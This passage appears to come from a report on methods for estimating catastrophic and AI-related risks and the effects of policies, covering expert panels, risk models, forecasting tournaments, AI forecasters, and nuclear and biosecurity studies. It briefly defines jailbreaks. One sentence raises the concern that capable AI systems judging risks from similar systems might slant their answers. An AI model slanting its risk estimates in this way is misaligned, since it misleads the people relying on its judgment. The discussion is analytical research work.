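Researchers have already used the classical model for very long-range questions. In 2019 and 2020, Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, used it to ask ten economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones, about economic growth as far ahead as 2300. The institute wanted to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the centuries, which depends partly on how rich people will be. In 2021, a second panel of ten considered future emissions. Panels of this size are normal for the method, whose practitioners want at least six experts and see little gain beyond 20. The AI risk panel run by Saeri and colleagues had 272 members, but interviewing and individually testing each of them would have cost much more per person.

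Small disagreements about growth become enormous over 280 years. If income per person grows by 1% a year, people end up 16 times as rich, and at 2% they end up 256 times as rich. A single best guess would hide nearly all of that uncertainty, so the case for asking experts for ranges is especially strong here. Weighting the experts is much harder to justify, because no seed question can test a 280-year forecast. Estimating an intervention's effect would also take two such forecasts, one with the intervention and one without, and the difference between them may be far smaller than the uncertainty in either.

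### From a scenario to an estimated risk

In AI, the most developed work has focused more on breaking questions into parts than on weighting experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method that their organisation, SaferAI, has tried mainly on cybercrime.

The modellers begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a small number that are plausible, common in past records or especially open to help from AI. They then split each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage if the attack succeeds. Next they estimate every parameter for a world without AI assistance, using past incidents where they can. To check these estimates,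 they sent 12 probabilities to an expert reviewer after secretly falsifying three of them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

The fourth and fifth steps link the parameters to what AI systems can do. For each parameter, the modellers choose a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, and pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They might ask an expert how likely a criminal group is to develop the malware it needs if it has access to an AI system that can reliably solve a given task but none harder. Once experts have answered for each task, the modellers can estimate the parameter for a new system from its benchmark results, without another panel.

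Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to collect the answers. Experts answer alone, discuss their answers together, and revise them individually. The organisers then combine the revised answers. The open discussion is the main difference from Delphi. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes and the confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. Skilled forecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

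In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total risk. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible risks. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the simulation doesn't use Cooke's performance weights.

In the model, a mitigation changes one or more parameters. In the example below, the mitigation is a monitoring tool that halves the chance that intruders go unnoticed. The figures are illustrative and leave out the uncertainty.

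| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | With AI and the monitoring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of breaking in | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of going unnoticed | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $60 million | $144 million | $72 million |

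The tool cuts the expected loss by $72 million a year. To reach this estimate, the experts only had to judge how well the tool catches intruders, which a company can test, rather than its effect on cybercrime as a whole. If another expert thinks the tool would cut the 30% only to 25%, the estimated saving falls to $24 million, and everyone can see where the experts disagree.

The table also assumes that criminals don't react. If they respond to the tool by trying 45 times a year instead of 30, the expected loss is $108 million and half the benefit disappears. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists the static nature of current models among their main weaknesses. Modellers can add reactions by attackers and defenders, but each one adds more parameters to estimate.

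Treating the steps as independent can cause even larger errors. Suppose an attack has four steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. But an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose there is an even chance that AI makes every step 90% likely to succeed or leaves every step at 10%. Each step still averages 50%, but the attack now succeeds 33% of the time. The workshop's participants thought most current models assume independence without justification. Fixing this takes a lot of work, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

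The workshop report also describes a design that includes safeguards as variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on others. In principle, such a model could account for overlap between measures such as audits and incident reporting. The drawback is again the number of judgments required. An outcome that depends on ten safeguards, each either present or absent, can need 1,024 separate probabilities.

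### Language models in place of experts

AI systems could supply those judgments far more cheaply than people. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels of five simulated experts by giving one language model five character descriptions, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The experts went through Delphi rounds, and another copy of the model summarised their replies.

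To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked the simulated experts to predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other systems. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the models were using what they knew about the systems. This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate the effect of a policy, because there is no set of similar results to learn from.

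The comparison with human experts is more relevant. In an earlier study by SaferAI researchers, two human panels estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware, and their answers differed by 17 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one of them. In a ransomware study, the AI panels gave much lower ransom figures than the human experts. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had misread an ambiguous question. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the study again, which organisers can rarely do with a human panel, and the GPT-5.1 panel then came within 6% of the human median.

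Agreement was worse on distant questions. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a sea-level study that had used Cooke's method for estimates as far ahead as 2300. For 2050, under strong warming, the AI panels' estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows which figures are right, but AI panels have so far matched human experts best on questions close to known data, and most long-run questions about AI are far from it.

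AI panels can also give a false impression of consensus. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas played by the same model disagreed by only 2.4 points on average, and by 0.5 after they had seen the summary. The same persona played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 at the end. Five personas on one model are much closer to one expert than to five, so organisers would learn more by using several models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns of a circularity that using several models wouldn't remove, because AI systems would still be estimating the dangers of systems much like themselves, and more capable ones might have reasons to slant their answers.

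### Short-range tests and missing pathways

Critics can fairly object that neither testing experts nor building models extends to the long run. An AI panel's seed questions might ask for the top score on a benchmark in six months or the number of reported AI incidents next quarter. Good answers show that an expert follows the field and knows the limits of that knowledge, but not that the expert can judge what a treaty signed in 2030 would do by 2080. Skill over months may not carry over to decades, and skill doesn't always carry over even between subjects. In 1988, Cooke and two colleagues found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions did not predict their results on questions from their own field.

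The supporters' best reply is that seed questions can at least identify people like Ben, whose 90% ranges miss the true answer more than half the time. It would be strange to trust his ranges for 2080 after they failed for next year. But ten seed questions provide almost no evidence of how well an expert judges very small probabilities.

Organisers could also choose seed questions that more closely resemble the real task. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions about uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI help. Similar experiments could compare people using an AI system with and without a safeguard. Experts would predict the difference before it was published, and their scores would measure their skill at estimating effects, though still only over days or weeks.

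Missing pathways are harder to deal with. For simplicity, SaferAI's models give zero probability to routes to harm that the modellers didn't include. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours historically common ones, and defend this because new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. A funder who cares about the next 50 years can't rely on that defence. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. A gradual slide into permanent authoritarian rule would probably be just as hard to model this way.

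The workshop's participants concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk. They thought this mattered less for comparing interventions, and the workshop report suggests that it is a good sign if several models rank interventions in the same order, even when their risk totals differ. But models that leave out the same pathways can all give the same wrong ranking. Suppose the modelled pathways carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and the missing ones carry 3%. A technical safeguard halves only the modelled risk, so it removes 1 percentage point. A treaty, once in force, cuts every risk by a third, which removes 0.67 points in the model but 1.67 in reality. Every model that omits the missing pathways will therefore rank the safeguard above the treaty, even though the treaty removes more risk.

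Modellers can add a term for the risks they left out, as engineers often do. Someone then has to estimate how large those risks are and how much each intervention would reduce them. For most long-run questions about AI, that term could be larger than the rest of the model, and experts would have to estimate it as a whole, much as they do in an ordinary survey.

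## The case for forecasting tournaments and forecasters with a proven record

Risk models leave out some judgments that people have to supply, and supporters of forecasting tournaments would choose those people by their track records. A tournament's organisers ask many people the same precisely worded questions, wait until the outcomes are known, and score everyone on accuracy alone, whether they are professors or amateurs.

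The argument grew out of disagreement among experts. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Someone who picks advisers by reputation may therefore get contradictory advice and have no way to decide whose to follow.

Scoring also gives people a reason to say what they believe, whereas an expert who exaggerates on an agreement scale faces no penalty. Suppose a forecaster thinks a treaty has a 30% chance of coming into force by 2030. If she says 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 50% to seem balanced, or 10% to seem hard-headed, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

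### How the ACE tournament found superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament in 2011. Over four years, research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

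Superforecasters were the volunteers in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year. Most people who now hold the title earned it this way, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

With thousands of entrants, some people will finish near the top by luck. If 2,000 forecasters were equally skilled, 40 would finish in the top 2%, and only about one of them would finish there again the next year by chance. Murphy and colleagues cite research by Mellers and others showing that the superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck cannot explain most of their success.

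The project also ran randomised experiments on what makes people accurate. Volunteers given short training in probability did better than those without it, and teams did better than people working alone. Superforecasters scored well on tests of reasoning and open-mindedness, and they revised their forecasts often, usually by small amounts. But the project put them in teams with one another, so their later scores reflect good working conditions as well as individual talent.

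The training encouraged forecasters to start from how often similar things have happened. *The Extinction Tournament* applies this to a question about natural pandemics. Centuries of records suggest a chance of about 25% per century, or 20% for the years to 2100. Medicine has improved, so the estimate should be lower. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated 4% and experts 8%, and both seem reasonable given the same history.

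Supporters think habits like this should help on unfamiliar subjects. They can add that a superforecaster's career usually doesn't depend on the answer, while the career of a researcher who studies AI catastrophe might. One objection is that ACE rewarded forecasts of events only months away, on subjects with plenty of precedents. Superforecasters may also know too little about AI to tell which precedents apply.

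### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates for all causes appeared earlier, was an attempt to combine the strengths of superforecasters and experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some accounts swap the two figures.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams. In the fourth, each mixed team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final forecasts.

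Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for accurate forecasts of intermediate events (such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange), for arguments that persuaded other participants, and for correctly guessing what others would forecast.

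The table gives the median estimates for AI, with nuclear war for comparison. The experts in each row are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that risk would lower it by 0.3 percentage points on the experts' estimate and by 0.038 on the superforecasters'. That difference could decide whether a foundation funds work on extinction or spends the money on something else, such as malaria. It matters much less for choosing among extinction threats, because both groups think extinction from AI is a little over five times as likely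 as extinction from nuclear war. It also wouldn't change the ranking of two AI safeguards that each remove a fixed share of the same risk.

The organisers hoped that debate would narrow the gap, but neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). When the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most had kept their earlier views.

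The two groups gave similar forecasts where they had data to work from, such as for global warming, how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, and AI systems' scores on three standard tests in 2030. So it is hard to blame their disagreement on carelessness or a poor grasp of probability. They disagreed mainly about events without precedent, which are the ones a funder of AI safety most needs to know about.

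The format may have made persuasion harder. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the debate was spread over 59 questions when a few deserved nearly all the attention. The organisers wanted each person to work on at least 15. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was recommending the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work to a participant who thought AI could never understand causality.

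Other participants described similar problems in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One remembered working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so many superforecasters may have had few experts to argue with in the later stages.

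Given these complaints, a smaller, livelier tournament might have brought agreement, but a funder can't treat either median as the product of a successful debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so short-range accuracy hasn't settled their disagreement either.

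### Reciprocal scoring, step by step

The payments for guessing other people's forecasts come from a method called reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed in 2021 for questions that will not resolve in time. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart.
2. Each member of group A predicts the median forecast of group B, and each member of group B predicts the median of group A.
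3. The organisers calculate both medians and score each person by the squared distance between prediction and median.
4. They pay the people who came closest, without waiting for the event.

Suppose the question is whether AI causes extinction by 2100, and group B's median is 2%. Someone in group A who predicted 3% is off by one percentage point and loses 1, while someone who predicted 10% is off by eight and loses 64.

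Members of group A have reason to do honest work because they don't know what group B will say. If they think group B is skilled and trying hard, the evidence is their best guide to its median forecast. They have to work out what a careful person would conclude, which means making a careful forecast of their own. Group B reasons the same way about group A.

The weakness is that payments don't depend on the truth. If everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, then 1% is the most profitable answer, whatever anyone believes. If an engineer in group A has seen unpublished results that justify a forecast of 10%, but group B has not, the engineer earns more by predicting the 2% they expect from group B. Likewise, if both groups underestimate how fast AI is advancing, the payments go to people who share that mistake or know how to imitate it.

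Researchers have tested the method with encouraging results, but they can test its accuracy only on questions whose answers eventually become known, and it is meant for questions that can't be checked this way. It probably works best where both groups can find most of the relevant evidence and have no shared reason to misread it, and those conditions are doubtful for AI.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If predicting others is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates. But people tend to assume that others think much as they do, so someone whose own view happened to be close to the group's median could score well without special insight.

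### A panel that answers every month

Forecasts from a one-off tournament go out of date, and in AI that happens quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks the same people new questions roughly every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel started in June 2025 with 339 experts, and the organisers also survey 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Murphy and colleagues deliberately recruited the kind of expert a policymaker would consult, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

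For most quantities, panellists give quantiles, as experts do in Cooke's model. One question asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' median 50th-percentile forecast was 18% and their median 25th-percentile forecast was 9%, so a typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Organisers can later check how well calibrated these ranges were.

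Quantiles also let the organisers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. If one expert's forecast centres on 10% and another's on 20%, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, then the average variance within the forecasts and the variance between their centres are both 25. Each source therefore accounts for half of the total variance. Murphy and colleagues found almost the same split across their questions, with 49% of the variation coming from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

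Panellists also explain their answers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and their explanations averaged 92 words. Nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations ran past 100 words, compared with a quarter of the experts'. These explanations should make it easier to see whether a forecaster was right for a good reason.

Some of the most important questions about AI are too vague to resolve from statistics, so the organisers of LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts which one the average LEAP panellist would choose in 2030 as the closest match to reality. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. This method resembles reciprocal scoring, since people are predicting a panel's opinion, but it is an important improvement because the 2030 panel will have seen what happened.

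LEAP could eventually produce a group of AI specialists with long records of scored forecasts on AI questions, which is what supporters of track records most want. For now, a funder can learn much more from it about what experts expect to happen than about what any intervention would change.

### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions about a single event or quantity that becomes known within months. This makes skilled forecasting much cheaper. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

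ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the main tests. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction platforms, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), as did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. In February, the median superforecaster on LEAP had expected AI to beat this benchmark's human baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

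Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

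Good Judgment also complained that forecasters could copy the market, because on questions from prediction platforms they see its probability before they answer. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market probabilities it was given, so it may have added almost nothing of its own.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much this matters. The table shows scores on market questions in August 2026. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50.

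| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right. But when Dominus tested the two entries separately, each beat the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and separate tests are fair because other people had already singled these two out. Copying the price therefore explains the scores of many weaker systems better than it explains the tie at the top.

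Anyone who wants to use AI forecasts on long-run interventions still faces a serious problem, because there is no active market in the chance of catastrophe with and without an audit law. The basic models scored 51.5 without a market price, which is a reason for caution about AI forecasts on such questions, although those models also lacked the research tools that the leading systems use.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a comparison that avoids two of Good Judgment's objections. Its ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season and can discuss them, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. When an event happens, the AI team's score against the professionals is:

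score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the AI and the professionals tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals said 80%, a score of −20 would correspond to an AI forecast of about 65%.

| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

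The summer result is equivalent to 79.8% against 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals' remaining lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This leaves little room for a large human advantage, though it doesn't prove the two teams are equal. The lead was also not significant in the spring season, for which Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gave a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The lower end is equivalent to about 76% against 80%.

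In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The AI team's results also support choosing forecasters by their records. Metaculus picks the team's ten AI systems by their scores on a separate set of questions, and a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, far worse than the chosen ten.

AI forecasts are cheap enough that an organiser could ask AI systems to judge every risk under every safety measure, which would be too much work for a human panel. These would be conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. But Alexander writes that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

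## Forecasts of what specific policies would do

For a conditional forecast, the organiser asks each panellist for the probability of a catastrophe as things stand and again supposing a certain policy is in force, then ranks policies by the difference. These forecasts come closest to giving the number a funder needs, though AI systems may still be weak at them.

The answers are already in percentage points, unlike ratings on an agreement scale. The organiser can also ask how much a grant would raise the chance of a policy being adopted. Comparing the answers to both questions shows whether panellists who rank the policies differently disagree about what a policy would do or about whether any government would adopt it.

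### Six policies against nuclear war

The fullest example of this approach is about nuclear weapons. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

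In a second survey, nearly all of the same people estimated how particular policies would change that risk. Everyone considered six:

- a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states
- "failsafe reviews", in which each of those states looks for ways that an accident or false alarm could lead to a launch
- an agreement among the five main nuclear powers to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspend high-risk uses
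- ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests
- a treaty to stop making material for bombs
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a launch

Williams and colleagues told panellists to count only what the policy itself would cause. An arms treaty between Russia and the United States might be a sign of better relations, for example, but panellists had to ignore that and consider only the treaty's limits on weapons. People may not be able to make this separation. The table gives the median answers.

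| Policy | Share of risk removed: experts | Share of risk removed: superforecasters | Points removed: experts | Points removed: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| End of president's sole authority | 10% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
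| Test ban | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ban on making bomb material | 9% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | 2.00 | 0.30 |

The two groups ranked the policies almost identically, although their estimates of the total risk differed fivefold. When Williams and colleagues asked where $500 million should go, both groups' average rankings put the six policies in the same order, from first to last: the network, failsafe reviews, limits on AI, the test ban, the ban on bomb material, and ending sole authority. As with the 2022 tournament's estimates for AI, the gap between the groups matters mainly when comparing these policies with other causes. The experts' estimate of how many percentage points of risk the network would remove is more than eight times the other group's.

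This agreement is not strong evidence that the order is right, since nobody can yet score either group's forecasts. The study's reciprocal scores don't help, because panellists who better predicted the experts' median forecasts had no distinctive views on how well the policies would work. Experts with longer careers, however, tended to expect less from the policies.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts put the network's effect between 0.02 and 4.4 points. Most of that range seems to come from disagreement about the total risk, because the share of risk they thought the network would remove ranged only from 10% to 51%.

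Multiplying the table's median percentage cut by the median risk also doesn't give the median reduction in percentage points, because the expert in the middle on one measure is rarely in the middle on the other. A 25% cut in a 5% risk is 1.25 points, but the median expert's answer worked out at 0.85. For the ban on bomb material, 9% of 5% is 0.45 points, but the median was 0.01. About 42% of experts expected that ban to have no effect, so the median fell among the smallest effects above zero, which probably came from experts who thought a nuclear catastrophe very unlikely. An average would have been much larger.

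The estimate for all six policies together gives a rough idea of how much they overlap. If each policy removed its share of whatever risk the others left, the experts' estimates for the individual policies would imply that 35% of the risk remained. The median expert thought 50% would remain, which suggests that many experts expected the policies to prevent some of the same wars. The superforecasters' estimates for the individual policies imply 64% remaining, but their median answer was 58%, so they seem to have expected no overlap. This check is loose because it uses medians.

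### From a policy's effect to the value of a grant

Panellists also estimated each policy's chance of adoption, with and without a $500 million grant to a nonprofit team working to get it adopted. As in the earlier treaty campaign example, multiplying the increase in that chance by the policy's effect gives a rough value for the grant.

| Policy | Experts: chance of adoption without and with the grant | Experts: expected points removed | Superforecasters: chance without and with the grant | Superforecasters: expected points removed |
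|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 15%, 25% | 0.085 | 10%, 18% | 0.0080 |
| Failsafe reviews | 15%, 30% | 0.075 | 7%, 10% | 0.0030 |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20%, 30% | 0.050 | 9%, 12% | 0.0012 |
| End of president's sole authority | 10%, 20% | 0.010 | 4%, 5% | 0.0002 |
| Test ban | 6.5%, 10% | 0.002 | 5%, 7% | 0.0002 |
| Ban on making bomb material | 5%, 6.5% | 0.0002 | 5%, 9% | 0.0004 |

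The calculation puts the top three policies in the same order for both groups, and that order matches the one each group chose directly. Lower down, the calculated and direct rankings differ. By the experts' figures, a grant to end the president's sole authority would do about five times as much good as one for the test ban, yet experts ranked it last for funding. Ending sole authority was also the only one of the six policies that anyone expected to increase the risk. About 8% of experts expected this, mostly because it might slow the American response in a crisis or weaken deterrence. Low rankings from these experts would worsen the policy's average rank but barely change its median effect.

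Williams and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness. The calculation depends heavily on the size of the war. If the grant for the network reduces the risk by 0.085 percentage points and the war would kill 10 million people, the grant saves 8,500 lives on average, at about $59,000 each. If the war would kill 500 million, the cost falls to about $1,200 per life. The survey covered only whether deaths would pass 10 million. A policy that works well against limited exchanges might do little against the largest wars, so a higher threshold could change the policies' ranking as well as their cost per life saved.

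*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* compared only the policies on its list. The organisers chose these from interviews, published proposals and advisers' suggestions, and they accept that the list leaned towards reducing nuclear forces rather than strengthening deterrence. The study also had very few participants from East Asia or Eastern Europe, although the network would need China, North Korea and Russia to join.

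*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study from the Carnegie Endowment, identified possible interventions by breaking the path to war into steps. Its 36 participants read about imaginary crises in which 25 people had died, then estimated the chance that each would escalate past a series of thresholds, such as a nuclear alert or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Their estimates varied enormously, but the exercise drew attention to two neglected ways to intervene, preventing nuclear alerts and limiting escalation after a first strike. A funder could use a similar exercise to list policies before asking a larger panel to estimate their effects.

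### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The closest equivalent for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which is about biological weapons. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With two safeguards also in place, the median expert's estimate was 0.4%.

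The first safeguard was for AI companies to keep the most advanced models closed, so that outsiders could not download and alter them, and to protect them against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The second was for major economies to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

The effect can be stated in three ways:

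reduction in risk = 1.25 − 0.40 = 0.85 percentage points

share of the total risk removed = 0.85 / 1.25 = 68%

share of the AI-related increase removed = 0.85 / (1.25 − 0.30) = 89%

A funder needs the first figure, not the more impressive-sounding last one, multiplied by the chance that AI gives non-experts this ability. If that chance were 20%, the safeguards' expected effect would be 0.17 percentage points, plus any effect they had if AI didn't do so. For example, screening orders could stop someone who never used AI. The 0.4% covers both safeguards together, so it doesn't show what either would achieve alone.

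Another of the study's scenarios soon came true. Experts put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, according to tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This scenario was therefore the most relevant one for policymakers in 2025, and a funder who had waited until the expected date would have acted years too late.

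Taken literally, the panel's forecasts also implied that the risk for 2028 was now about 1.5%. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result, and the median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels had few or no members in common, and some of the later panellists may have expected better safeguards or not known about the test. But people asked in advance may also overestimate how much news will change their minds. If so, their forecasts of policies' effects could be too large for the same reason.

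### A forecast of an effect that someone could check

Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether forecasters could predict the result of a randomised trial. In the trial, Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI systems from the summer of 2025. The table compares the median forecasts with the result.

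| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Difference made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The difference in the trial was not statistically significant, so AI gave these novices no detectable help. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, though with samples this small the gap between them could be chance. The superforecasters' median forecasts were clearly closer to the actual success rates. But the difference between the two conditions is what matters for judging an intervention, and the superforecasters' medians imply a difference of 8 points and the virologists' 10, so both were wrong by about the same amount. A tournament that scored only the success rates would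 not show that the two groups did about equally badly on the difference. The virologists' larger mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave a median estimate of 0.7% if a future trial were to find success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A trial of a safeguard could inform a panel in the same way. Researchers would measure how much the safeguard reduced novices' success, and the panel would only have to judge what that meant for the risk of an epidemic.

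The explicit risk model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a check on the biological forecasts, though it covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimates that if AI coached people in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. The panel's 0.3% and 1.25% are similar, but this agreement is weak support because Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. That range is also much wider than the effect attributed to the two safeguards, which is 0.85 percentage points.

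### The 2023 workshop on AI policy

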